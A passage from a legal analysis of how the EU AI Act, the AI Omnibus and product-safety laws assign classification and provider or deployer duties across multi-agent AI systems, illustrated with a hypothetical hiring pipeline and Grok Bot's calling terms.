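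Paragraph 90 could raise the total to three. In it, the European Commission writes that a system that meets one of the exemption conditions is still high-risk if it belongs to a larger whole that materially influences decisions in a high-risk use. Taken literally, this makes Parser's agent high-risk in its own right, so Parser would need an assessment because of something a customer built.

This would be an odd result. Parser has to classify its agent before selling it, based on the purpose Parser intends, and Integrator's product may not exist yet. It makes more sense that Parser keeps the exemption for the agent as it sells it, while Integrator can't rely on that exemption for the combined product. The answer would change if Parser advertised its agent as the front end of a ranking system, because the combination would then be part of Parser's declared purpose.

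The same paragraph also denies the exemption to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", and here it sets no condition about influence or purpose. The Commission gives an agent that schedules interviews as an example of an exempt system. Under this wording, that agent would become high-risk as soon as someone made it a sub-agent, even though paragraph 76 would let it keep its exemption. The Commission probably did not intend this and could fix it by repeating the conditions from paragraphs 75 and 76.

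Bristows' approach is easier to apply because a company knows what it has put on the market, whereas it may have to guess how much its output influences a customer's decision. But if marketing alone decided what counts as one system, a vendor could control the answer by selling the three clerical programs from the earlier example as separate products, which the Commission wants to prevent. A reasonable compromise would be to use marketing to determine who needs an assessment and joint influence to determine what it must cover.

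### What tests of single agents can miss

The Commission looks at the whole to prevent evasion. Another possible reason is that tests of single agents may not predict how a group will behave.

In the hiring pipeline, Parser's agent could pass a test while misreading only a few CVs in a thousand, and Ranker's agent could rank candidates perfectly when given accurate tables. Integrator still wouldn't know from these results what happens when Ranker's agent receives a table that wrongly shows a gap in employment and treats the gap as real.

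Bristows points to a related problem with oversight. The Act relies on human review, but nobody sees the intermediate steps when agents pass work along a chain. Parser's table is one of those steps, and only Integrator could arrange for someone to check it against the CV. This gives some support for assessing Integrator's whole product, but it doesn't justify treating a team of agents as high-risk just because it is a team. Agents that write a marketing plan together may check each other's work badly, but Annex III doesn't list writing marketing plans as a high-risk use.

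Paragraph 75 would also not cover some problems that arise between agents. Agents that serve different users may have no joint purpose, in which case a regulator would have no basis for classifying them as one system.

Suppose all sixty applicants for a job use agents that rewrite their CVs to match the vacancy, until the CVs no longer help anyone tell the applicants apart. The European Commission places such tools outside the high-risk category for hiring because the applicant, not the employer, controls them. Each agent would remain a separate system outside the high-risk rules, however harmful their combined effect.

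### Pipelines that nobody designed

Integrator chose Parser and Ranker in advance and sells the combination for hiring, so the joint purpose is easy to find. Suppose instead that a manager at Employer gives a general-purpose assistant sixty applications and asks for a shortlist. The assistant searches a public directory of agents, selects one that reads documents, one that compares texts and one that checks qualifications, and returns five names. The three suppliers have never heard of Employer or of each other, nobody has declared a joint purpose, and the combination no longer exists by the evening.

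The joint output clearly influences decisions about individuals. This is enough under the opening sentence of paragraph 75, which requires a combined purpose or joint outputs. But the sentence on agentic systems requires an intended high-risk purpose. A system's intended purpose is the one its provider specifies, and this combination has no obvious provider. On a strict reading, the rule for agentic systems would therefore not cover the most agentic pipelines.

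A regulator could avoid this problem by starting with the assistant. If its provider advertised it for general office work without excluding hiring, paragraph 12 makes the assistant high-risk even before it selects any agents. The agents are then just tools that a high-risk system uses, so it doesn't matter that their suppliers never declared a joint purpose. If the provider did exclude hiring, Employer has used the assistant for a new purpose and may itself become the provider under Article 25(1).

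This reply establishes which company is responsible, but not what that company should assess. A provider must complete the assessment before putting the assistant on the market, when it doesn't yet know which agents the assistant will select. If the directory lists 50 agents for each of the three jobs, there are 125,000 possible combinations, and any supplier could update its agent at any time.

The provider could restrict the assistant to an approved catalogue for hiring tasks. Bristows cites selecting tools from a documented catalogue as an example of behaviour that a provider can foresee, test and assess for risk. With ten agents for each job, there would be 1,000 combinations, which automated tests could realistically cover. But the provider would have to know its suppliers in advance, and the assistant would lose much of the flexibility that makes run-time selection attractive.

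The draft burdens suppliers most. The company behind the text-comparison agent does not know that its agent was used in hiring. If it sold the agent for general use, the agent could have a high-risk purpose under paragraph 12. Read literally, paragraph 90 would then deny the company an exemption for procedural work because the agent was part of an agentic system. Almost any versatile agent in a public directory could therefore be high-risk unless its provider had carefully excluded all the relevant Annex III uses.

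The European Commission describes the high-risk category as limited and proportionate, so it is unlikely to want this result. Suppliers could partly protect themselves by listing excluded uses on the card that describes their agent, and the assistant's scaffold could refuse to call an agent for an excluded task, but this would work only if most directories and orchestrators adopted the same format.

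### How much influence is material

The phrase "materially influence" comes from Article 6(3), where it helps determine whether a system can be exempt. Under Recital 53 of the Act, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making. In paragraph 75, the European Commission uses the same phrase to determine how many systems there are. This is slightly circular, because measuring a system's influence requires first knowing what the system is.

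The Commission also varies its wording. It puts a tool for evaluating candidates in the high-risk hiring category if the tool "appreciably influences" the decision-making process, but it describes a specific recommendation as playing a "decisive role". These do not sound like the same threshold, because an agent that moved a few candidates up or down by two places might have an appreciable influence without a decisive one.

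The rejected payroll clerk could fairly argue that Parser's table determined the outcome of her case, because it put her in 41st place. For an applicant whose dates Parser's agent copied correctly, the table made no more difference than a careful typist would have. The answer may therefore depend on whether we consider the worst case, the typical case or the role the agent was designed to play.

The Commission's examples suggest that the designed role matters most. The Commission exempts the searchable CV database even though a wrong date there could also hide an applicant from a recruiter. The difference is that a person searches the database, while Ranker's agent works directly from Parser's table. This distinction seems defensible because a recruiter can open the original CV, which Ranker's agent never receives. It would help if the Commission gave this reason in the final guidelines.

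A provider such as Integrator could try to measure the influence by having people enter the same sixty CVs by hand, ranking the applicants from both sets of tables and counting how many move into or out of the top ten. If two dropped out and two others replaced them, the change would have affected four of the sixty applicants, or about 7%. The Commission has not set a threshold for this figure. The test also measures Parser's errors more than its influence, since a perfect agent would score zero even if the ranking depended on it completely.

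One argument for leaving the standard vague is that companies could evade a precise one. If the Commission set a limit of 10% of an applicant's final score, for example, a company could divide its ranking among eleven equal modules, each below the limit. A regulator who looks at the modules' joint output avoids this problem, and Integrator's whole product clearly influences hiring.

The vagueness causes more trouble with components at the edges of the system. Suppose Integrator adds a general translation service for foreign CVs, and the service translates "head of payroll" as "payroll assistant". The ranking relies on the translation, so it is hard to call the service separable under paragraph 76. If treating the service as part of the system only means that Integrator has to test the translations too, an overly broad rule adds a few extra tests. But if it makes the translation company the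 provider of a high-risk system, suppliers will have good reason to dispute every borderline case or refuse to sell to companies like Integrator.

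## How product-safety law treats assembled products

The hiring pipeline is high-risk because Annex III lists hiring. The AI Act's other route to high-risk status, Article 6(1), starts from goods that the EU regulated long before AI agents existed, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Manufacturers make these goods partly from other companies' parts, so lawmakers have had to decide who is responsible for each part and who is responsible for the whole product.

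### Safety components under Article 6(1)

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if a law listed in Annex I covers it, either as a product or as a safety component of one, and requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. The pipeline does not meet the first condition because Annex I lists no law on recruitment software.

In the AI Omnibus, the European Union rewrote the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). A component still qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The new wording adds that a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The European Commission had already interpreted the old definition this way in its draft classification guidelines, so the amendment mostly turns that interpretation into law.

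A vision system that stops a robot when someone walks into its cell has a safety function. Software that tunes the flame in a gas boiler to save fuel doesn't, but the Commission would still call it a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only learns when to heat the house is not a safety component, since the worst result of a failure is discomfort or a higher bill. Because the classification also depends on what happens when the software fails, a provider can't avoid it just by stating a different purpose in the manual.

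Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows three further paragraphs in Article 6. The first excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, automation and performance. The second brings them back in if their failure would endanger health and safety. Unlike the definition, it does not mention property, so it is unclear whether efficiency software counts if its failure could destroy an expensive machine but not endanger people. The third disregards outside assessments that a product needs only for reasons such as radio interference.

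The draft guidelines give the term a narrower meaning for critical infrastructure, which falls under Annex III. There, the Commission counts only systems with a direct protective function. Jones Day points out that this appears to exclude systems that could be dangerous if they malfunction but are not meant to protect anything.

Some Annex I laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official technical standards. When determining the AI system's risk category, the Commission still treats such a product as one that needs outside assessment, because otherwise a company could change the category by choosing a different procedure. The manufacturer can still choose the procedure, so adding AI does not automatically require an outside assessor.

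The Commission says that a safety component belongs in the overall safety assessment of its product, even if its provider also sells it separately. The component may be an update, an add-on or a remote service. This resembles the Commission's rule on combined systems for listed uses, but it is easier to apply because the product, such as a robot or a boiler, has a physical boundary that an agent pipeline lacks.

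### Three ways to sign for a whole

Product laws outside the AI Act treat assembled products differently. The table compares the Machinery Regulation, the Medical Device Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software.

| Law | Unit | Who signs for the whole | What travels with a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | A machine, or linked machines that work as one | Manufacturer of the machine or the linked group | For an unfinished part, a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions |
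| Medical Device Regulation | A device, which can be a single software module | The device's manufacturer, or whoever combines finished devices into a pack | The device's CE marking and instructions, including limits on use |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A product plus its manufacturer's own remote processing | The product's manufacturer | A declaration of conformity and the security information an integrator needs |

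### Machines made of machines

The Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a machine as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, assembled for a specific application. Several machines also count as one if they serve the same end and someone has arranged and controlled them to "function as an integral whole". A bottling line with a filler, a capper and a labeller from three manufacturers can therefore count as one machine made of three machines. The line's manufacturer is the company that sells it under its own name, or the factory that builds it for its own use. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover risks from interactions between the machines.

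Partly completed machinery is an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself and that its maker intends only to be built into something else. A typical example is an industrial robot arm without a gripper or a task. The maker must meet the relevant safety requirements, except those that only the final installer can meet. The maker must then sign a declaration of incorporation and supply assembly instructions. The declaration lists the requirements the part fulfils and states that nobody may put the part into service until the finished machine has its own declaration of conformity.

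The company that builds the finished machine adds these papers to its technical file, assesses the whole machine, signs the declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. The maker of the part is still responsible for what the declaration of incorporation covers. Authorities can also ask each company who supplied it and whom it supplied, going back at least ten years.

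The regulation sometimes applies a requirement to only part of a machine. Safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour" always need an outside assessment. If such a system is built into a machine and has not been sold separately, only that system needs the assessment. The regulation's definitions do not explain "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model that its developer froze before sale qualifies. Official guidance may help, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article last updated in November 2026, reports that only four chapters of that guidance have been published and that the drafts on AI safety functions still lack full approval.

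The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should therefore not need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

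Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move, arguing that AI is taking over from mechanical safeguards and that its failure could kill someone. The criticism has more force on content, which depends on what the Commission writes, than on timing, because the AI Act's own rules for AI in products start on the same date. The move may affect few machines at first, since relatively few are likely to meet the high-risk test at present, according to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). The UK government follows the subject because the Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland.

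### Medical modules and procedure packs

Medical devices stay in Section A, so the AI Act applies to them alongside the Medical Device Regulation. But the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it can limit the Act's requirements because a Section A law already gives equivalent protection.

Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities, lets a manufacturer divide software into modules. A hospital system might have one module that sends bills and another that calculates drug doses. Only the dose module has a medical purpose, so only it is a medical device. The manufacturer must identify the boundary between the modules. But if they work together, the whole combination, including the connections, must be safe and must not impair the medical module.

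In the pipeline, this would make Ranker's agent the regulated module and Parser's agent an ordinary one. Integrator would still have to show that bad tables don't spoil the ranking. As with the exemption for minor tasks, Parser's lighter status would not extend to Integrator's product.

Article 22 of the Medical Device Regulation has a separate rule for companies that combine finished devices. It covers procedure packs, which are products packaged together for a specific medical purpose, such as the instruments for a knee operation, and systems, which are similar combinations that need not share a package. If the devices already have their CE markings and the company respects their intended purposes, the company does not need a new conformity assessment. Instead, it signs a statement that it has checked the products' compatibility, followed their manufacturers' instructions and passed on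 the necessary information. If the combination does not suit the devices' original purposes, it becomes a device in its own right, and the company takes on a manufacturer's duties.

The AI Act has no such simplified route for combining finished systems. If it did, the route could depend on what Parser wrote in its instructions. If Parser sold its table for recruiters to search, and Integrator used it for automatic ranking, Integrator would need a full assessment. This test would be easier to apply than asking whether the table "materially influences" a decision. I would be wary of the compatibility statement, though, because a table with the wrong dates is still compatible with Ranker's agent, which processes it without raising an error.

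### The Cyber Resilience Act's boundary

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies in full from 11 December 2027. Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws that can apply to agents alongside the AI Act, for example when a coding agent's work ends up in a product with digital elements.

Under this law, a product includes its remote data processing if the manufacturer designed the software for that processing, or took responsibility for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without the processing. If Integrator gave Employer an app to install, the product would include the scaffold on Integrator's servers. It would probably not include Parser's, Ranker's or Modelmaker's servers, because those companies designed their services independently. A service that customers use only through a website is generally not a product, so without the app Integrator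 might have no product to sign for.

The manufacturer must also take care that third-party components do not compromise the product's security. This includes free, open-source components, so Integrator would have to check the agent library even though the library's developers have no duties to Integrator under the AI Act's rule for suppliers. Integrator would also need a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of at least the top-level components. It would keep the list in its technical documentation and would not have to publish it. A regulator could use such lists to find products that contain a faulty library, but Integrator's list might not include Ranker's agent, which Integrator calls over the internet and never installs.

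Under European Union law, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. If the declaration covers nothing beyond Integrator's servers, Integrator may still have to show separately that its connection to Ranker is secure.

### Parser and Ranker as machine parts

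If machinery law applied to the pipeline, Ranker's agent would count as a finished machine rather than partly completed machinery, because it performs a specific application, ranking candidates, and Ranker sells it to other customers as a finished product. Parser's agent is a closer case, but it would also count as finished, because reading CVs is a specific application and recruiters can use the tables directly. Integrator's product would then be an assembly of the two machines. All three companies would have to sign a declaration of conformity, whereas under the AI Act Parser probably does not need a conformity assessment.

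Parser could still sell a stripped-down version that works only inside other companies' products. It would then sign a declaration of incorporation and supply assembly instructions. In them, it might explain that the agent handles single-column CVs reliably but sometimes mixes up dates in two-column ones, and that nobody should rank applicants on an employment gap without checking the original CV. That check might have saved the payroll clerk's application.

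Finished parts would sometimes be hard to distinguish from unfinished ones. The definition of partly completed machinery raised concerns under the older directive, even though people could physically inspect the machinery. A supplier might also describe a finished agent as unfinished to avoid the full assessment.

The machinery model has two strengths. The company that joins the parts has to consider how they interact, so Integrator would have to ask what Ranker's agent does with a wrong table. And if a regulator found a flaw in Ranker's agent, the records of suppliers and customers would let it find out from Ranker which companies had bought the agent, even if no public register listed the agent as a part of their products.

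The declaration of incorporation also has an advantage over the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires. Parser and Integrator negotiate that agreement, and the next customer might get a different one. A declaration has a fixed structure and accompanies every copy of the part, so even a company too small to bargain with its suppliers would get it.

The comparison weakens when a part's performance depends on its input. A lifting chain with a two-tonne limit has roughly the same limit in any crane. Parser might measure three errors per thousand CVs, but if nearly all of its test CVs had one column, the figure is a poor guide to the error rate in a country where two columns are normal. The declaration would need to describe the test data as well as the result, and Integrator would have to compare that data with the applications its customers receive.

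Changes after sale are a bigger problem. A gearbox stays in the machine until someone replaces it, but Parser can change its agent on its own servers overnight, for every customer at once. The European Union requires makers of partly completed machinery to keep series production in conformity and their declarations up to date, but that alone doesn't require Integrator to test the combination again. Integrator could demand a fixed version and advance notice of changes. This would make Parser's agent behave more like a gearbox, but it would also delay useful corrections. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with software after sale more directly. It requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, but it doesn't require them to fix a ranking that is merely getting worse.

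Under the machinery model, someone is supposed to read the assembly instructions, build the machine, assess it and sign for it, all before first use. An orchestrator that picks a CV reader from a directory at run time and calls it a minute later leaves no time for anyone to sign. The Machinery Regulation already allows declarations of incorporation to be provided through a machine-readable code, so the orchestrator could at least check that a part has a declaration. The integrator could also sign in advance for any part that met certain conditions, as a drill's manufacturer can specify which bits fit. However, diameter and shank type cover most of what matters for a drill bit, while no equally short specification exists for an agent that reads CVs.

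## Who is the provider and who is the deployer

Under machinery law, the company that joins the parts is responsible for the whole machine. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is the provider, which has most of the duties for a high-risk system, including the conformity assessment. The deployer has fewer duties, including following the instructions for use, assigning competent people to oversee the system and retaining the logs it controls.

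Broadly, the provider is the company that puts its name on a system, even if it charges nothing, and the deployer is whoever uses the system for non-private purposes. Articles 3(3) and 3(4) of the EU AI Act define the two terms, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the definitions. The guidelines are not binding and concern Article 50, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but the definitions are the same throughout the Act.

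### Roles in the hiring pipeline

Integrator is the provider of the recruitment product because it put the product together and sells it under its own name. The definition doesn't require a provider to write every part itself.

Employer is the deployer. According to the European Commission, a company has authority over a system if it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how the system is used, including its outputs. The company does not need technical control. Employer can't look inside Ranker's agent or change it, but Employer chose to use the product for its vacancies and to reject everyone below tenth place.

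The recruiter who reads the summaries is not a separate deployer. Neither is a freelancer who runs the product for Employer under its control. The answer might change if Employer gave the vacancy to a recruitment agency and let the agency decide whether and how to use AI. The Commission says a company that commissions an advertisement on those terms is not a deployer. By analogy, the agency would be the deployer here, even though Employer makes the job offer.

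Parser and Ranker are providers of the agents they sell under their own names, and Modelmaker is the provider of a general-purpose model. The library's developers have neither role, because a library is not an AI system.

Whether Integrator is also a deployer of Ranker's agent is less clear. Integrator chose the agent and calls it for every vacancy, which looks like use under its authority. But Employer decides what the ranking is for, which could count against treating Integrator as a deployer. The answer matters because Article 26(4) requires a deployer that controls a high-risk system's input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Integrator controls which tables Ranker's agent receives, so if it is a deployer, it might have to check whether the tables are reliable for every kind of CV. But Integrator has to test its whole product for accuracy anyway,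 so being a deployer as well would probably add little to its duties.

| Company | Role when Integrator sells the product | Role when Employer builds the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Modelmaker | Provider of a general-purpose model | Same |
| Library's authors | None | None |
| Parser | Provider of its own agent, probably exempt from the high-risk rules | Same |
| Ranker | Provider of its own high-risk agent | Same |
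| Integrator | Provider of the product, possibly also deployer of Ranker's agent | Not involved |
| Employer | Deployer | Provider and deployer |

### When Employer builds the pipeline itself

If Employer's IT department rents Modelmaker's model, downloads the library, buys access to both agents and writes its own scaffold, Employer is both provider and deployer. Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, a November 2026 article on a German law firm's blog, reaches the same conclusion about any company that builds an agent for internal use. Employer would need a conformity assessment even though nobody else will use the software.

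The European Commission gives in-house systems as an example of what makes an organisation a provider. Employer might still argue that it never put an unbranded internal tool into service "under its own name", but accepting this would create a strange loophole. Paying a consultancy to write the scaffold would not stop Employer from being a provider, since the definition includes companies that have a system developed.

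The line between buying a system and building one is less clear. The Commission treats customers as merely using a system if they integrate it into their existing processes "without the need for modifications or additional components". An employer that uploads tables to Ranker's agent by hand is therefore only a deployer. If the employer writes a twenty-line script to send Parser's tables to Ranker's agent automatically, it has added a component, but it would be harsh to make it a provider for that. A better test might be whether the combination does something that neither supplier sells.

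Building the pipeline in-house has one advantage for compliance. The provider would know about the email tool, because its own staff connected it.

### How a third party becomes the provider

Roles can change after a system is on the market. Under Article 25(1), any distributor, importer, deployer or "other third-party" can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways (Springlex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*).

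A company becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A staffing firm would become the provider this way if it resold Integrator's product as its own "StaffRank". In this case, the Act lets the two companies allocate the obligations differently by contract, so Integrator could agree to keep maintaining the documentation.

This rule could also apply to Ranker's agent. If Integrator offered the agent as a separate module called "Integrator Rank", Integrator would become its provider. But when the agent is an unseen part of a larger product, it makes more sense to treat Integrator as the provider of the larger system and Ranker as still the provider of the agent.

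A company also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system. This is broadly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The employer's email tool may be such a modification, because it turned a ranked list into automatic rejections.

The last way is to change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Digitalisierung & Recht gives the example of a company that uses an all-purpose agent to screen and evaluate job applications. Integrator also changed the purpose of Parser's agent if Parser sold it only to fill a database for recruiters to search and Integrator connected it to an automatic ranking.

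Under a separate rule in Article 25(3), the manufacturer of a product such as a medical device can count as the provider of its safety components. This rule doesn't affect hiring software.

### What the original provider still owes

When a third party takes over as provider, the original provider stops being the provider only of "that specific AI system", so Ranker, for example, would still be the provider of its agent for all its other customers.

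The original provider must also cooperate with the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the adopted text of the AI Omnibus, sets out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

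Under the second item, Parser would have to tell Integrator about the problem with two-column CVs only if Parser knew about it. Parser probably didn't know if nearly all of its test CVs had one column. Technical access may therefore be more valuable than documents, because Integrator could run its own tests of the agent with two-column CVs.

The duty doesn't apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Parser could say this in its terms, but doing the same wouldn't help Ranker, because its agent is already high-risk.

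The exception is badly drafted because it excludes all of "this paragraph", including the rule that releases the original provider from its role. Read literally, it would release a company that prohibited nothing but keep a company that prohibited high-risk uses as the provider of the altered system. The legislators can't have wanted this, and the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation, so the exception presumably covers only those duties.

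A more serious objection is that one sentence in the terms lets a supplier avoid helping anyone. The supplier will lose careful customers in hiring, but a careless customer may use the agent anyway and become the provider of a system it cannot properly assess. The prohibition in Parser's terms does not help the applicant in that case.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires both companies to make a written agreement on the help a provider needs from its suppliers. Integrator would therefore also be in breach if it never asked for one.

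The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things such a supplier might supply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (June 2026) still describes the older list, which began with AI systems, tools and services. Modelmaker might have argued that its model was none of these, although a model that runs on Modelmaker's servers looks very much like a service. The addition rules out that argument, but none of the Omnibus's recitals explains why it was made.

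Only Article 25(2) contains the exception for systems whose provider has "clearly specified" that they are not to be made high-risk. If Parser prohibits automatic ranking in its terms but knowingly sells to Integrator for that purpose, the wording of Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement. It would be unreasonable to expect one if Integrator hid the use from Parser.

The open-source exception in Article 25(4) exempts the library's authors. It covers "tools, services, processes, or components" but, unlike the duty, does not mention AI systems. If Parser published its entire agent as open source, it might therefore still need an agreement with every company that built the agent into a high-risk product.

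The exception expressly excludes general-purpose models, even free ones. Suppose Integrator replaced Modelmaker's model with an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download. That model's developer would then need a written agreement with Integrator, but might not know that Integrator exists. The licence could perhaps serve as the agreement, although a typical open-source licence disclaims all warranties and promises no assistance, which is nearly the opposite of what Article 25(4) requires.

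### What Integrator can demand, and from whom

Article 25 and the other high-risk rules apply to hiring systems only from 2 December 2027. Until then, Integrator has to rely on its bargaining power with Parser and Ranker.

Modelmaker's position is different because the model rules already apply. Article 53 requires it to provide documentation of its model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on the model. The European Commission has been able to enforce the model rules, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

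| Source of information | Basis | What Integrator can ask for | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelmaker | Article 53 now, Article 25(4) later | Capabilities, limitations, formats, help with testing | Results for Integrator's own prompts |
| Library's authors | None | Nothing beyond the public code | Any promise to fix faults |
| Parser | Article 25(4), perhaps also 25(2) | Error rates, known failures, test access | Failures Parser has not discovered |
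| Ranker | Article 25(4), plus the instructions every high-risk system needs | Accuracy, proper inputs, effect of employment gaps | Results with Parser's faulty tables |
| Employer | No duty under Article 25 | Whatever the sales contract provides | Tools that Employer connects later |

Article 25(4) requires an agreement on what is "necessary" but does not entitle Integrator to any particular document, and Modelmaker and a small integrator may disagree about what "necessary" means. The article refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which should rule out an agreement that promises almost nothing. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms, which would help small companies most.

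Suppliers further up the supply chain are harder to reach. Parser's agent may run on a model from a company that Integrator has never heard of. One could argue that this model is also "integrated in" Integrator's high-risk system, so Integrator and the model's supplier would need an agreement. In practice, Integrator would do better to require Parser to pass on the relevant information and tell it about any change of model.

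Employer is not Integrator's supplier, so Article 25 does not require it to tell Integrator about the email tool. As a deployer, Employer must monitor the product and inform Integrator where relevant, but it may not consider a tool relevant if it works perfectly. A technical fix by Integrator is easier than a legal one, because Integrator's scaffold runs the tool and could report every new connection.

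CERRE observes that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. Official guidance on these cases would be useful. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the Commission would issue guidelines on value-chain responsibilities in 2026. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists these guidelines separately from those on substantial modification. Nothing suggests that the value-chain guidelines had been published by early December 2026.

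### Agents that deal with people

Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the provider to design a system so that people know they are interacting with AI. In its July transparency guidelines, the European Commission adds that an agent must also disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting, including when it works with other agents. This second disclosure is sensible, but Article 50(1) doesn't mention it.

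The Commission accepts that a provider may not know in advance whether its agent will deal with people. The provider must then design and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is "reasonably likely". In May, Conventus Law called a similar rule in the draft guidelines a meaningful expansion, because it extended disclosure from cases where interaction is certain to those where it is plausible. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

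This rule could apply to Integrator even though Employer connected the email tool. A standard rejection from an address that accepts no replies is probably not an interaction, because the Commission requires that a two-way exchange be possible. But if the payroll clerk could write back to ask about the supposed gap, and the orchestrator answered, Integrator should have designed the orchestrator to reveal that it is an AI acting for Employer. Integrator would have difficulty arguing that nobody expected a recruitment product that accepts extra tools to contact applicants.

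Parser's agent has no such duty, because the Commission excludes calls between AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. Ranker's case is less clear, because the order of its list reaches the recruiter. But the list arrives through Integrator's summary, and the rule covers only direct interaction, so Ranker probably has no duty either. Mishcon de Reya notes that a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content does not extend to an agent's intermediate steps.

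Companies that only host or transmit AI-generated content are not deployers, because they have no authority over how the AI is used. The Commission merely encourages them to preserve any labels. The company that hosts Employer's email would therefore not be a deployer. The same might be true of a public directory that lists agents without choosing among them, although the guidelines don't discuss directories. A company whose orchestrator selects an agent and sends it a task does much more than transmit content.

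### An agent whose user answers for it

Some companies try to assign responsibility through their terms. In November 2026, SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok and still often called xAI, let its agent Grok Bot make telephone calls for customers in the United States. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) reports that the terms name the customer as the "caller of record" and make customers responsible for charges and commitments that result from the agent's actions, even ones they did not intend or anticipate.

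The customer has some control. EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* reports that customers must approve each call before it starts, can follow a live transcript and can disconnect at any time. In a demonstration Hembree describes, the bot negotiated a Comcast internet bill for about 25 minutes and reportedly asked its user for approval before accepting the final terms.

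Grok Bot also has parts from several companies. Elon Musk announced in October that it would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026). Users can also add bots made by other users, but under SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms* (2026), they do so entirely at their own risk.

If SpaceXSI offered the same service in the EU, it would be the provider regardless of its terms, because it develops the agent and markets it under its own name. A customer using the service privately would not be a deployer, so they could be the "caller of record", bound by whatever the bot agreed to on the telephone, and still have no role under the AI Act. A self-employed plumber who used the bot to chase unpaid invoices would be a deployer, because that is professional use.

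The terms would partly satisfy Article 50. According to Hembree, the bot must identify itself on each call as a virtual assistant acting on someone's behalf, and users can't turn this off. But Digitalisierung & Recht reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a general label such as "assistant" is not enough. The bot might have to say it is an AI, because some virtual assistants are human.

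Contracts can still determine who pays, but even that is uncertain here. RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026) reports that Musk has promised, without giving details, that the company would cover mistaken purchases, while the company's policy makes the user responsible. SpaceXSI would still be the provider in either case.

A contract can affect roles indirectly if it limits what a system is for. Suppose Employer had the bot telephone ten applicants and score their answers. If SpaceXSI had clearly excluded hiring, Employer would have changed the bot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, and SpaceXSI would owe it no cooperation. A clause that only makes the customer responsible for everything doesn't rule out any use. Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, a bot sold for any purpose might be high-risk from the start,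 with SpaceXSI as its provider. A specific exclusion would protect SpaceXSI better than a broad disclaimer.

A hobbyist who makes a third-party bot and publishes it under her own name may be a provider even if she charges nothing, because the exemption for private activity covers only deployers.

### Several roles, many hands

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the separation between provider and deployer "collapses in composite agentic architectures". In their example, a deployer takes an open-weight language model, wraps it in a loop built with the agent library LangChain, and connects it to a live database. They write that the Act has no clear framework for attributing liability for what the combination does.

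Under the Act, the company in this example is both provider and deployer because it has built a new AI system and put it into service. The same is true of Employer when it builds its own pipeline. The model's developer remains the provider of the model. The European Commission expressly accepts that one company can have several roles for the same system. Osmond and Jego are right that this doesn't settle liability, but whether the payroll clerk gets compensation depends mostly on other laws.

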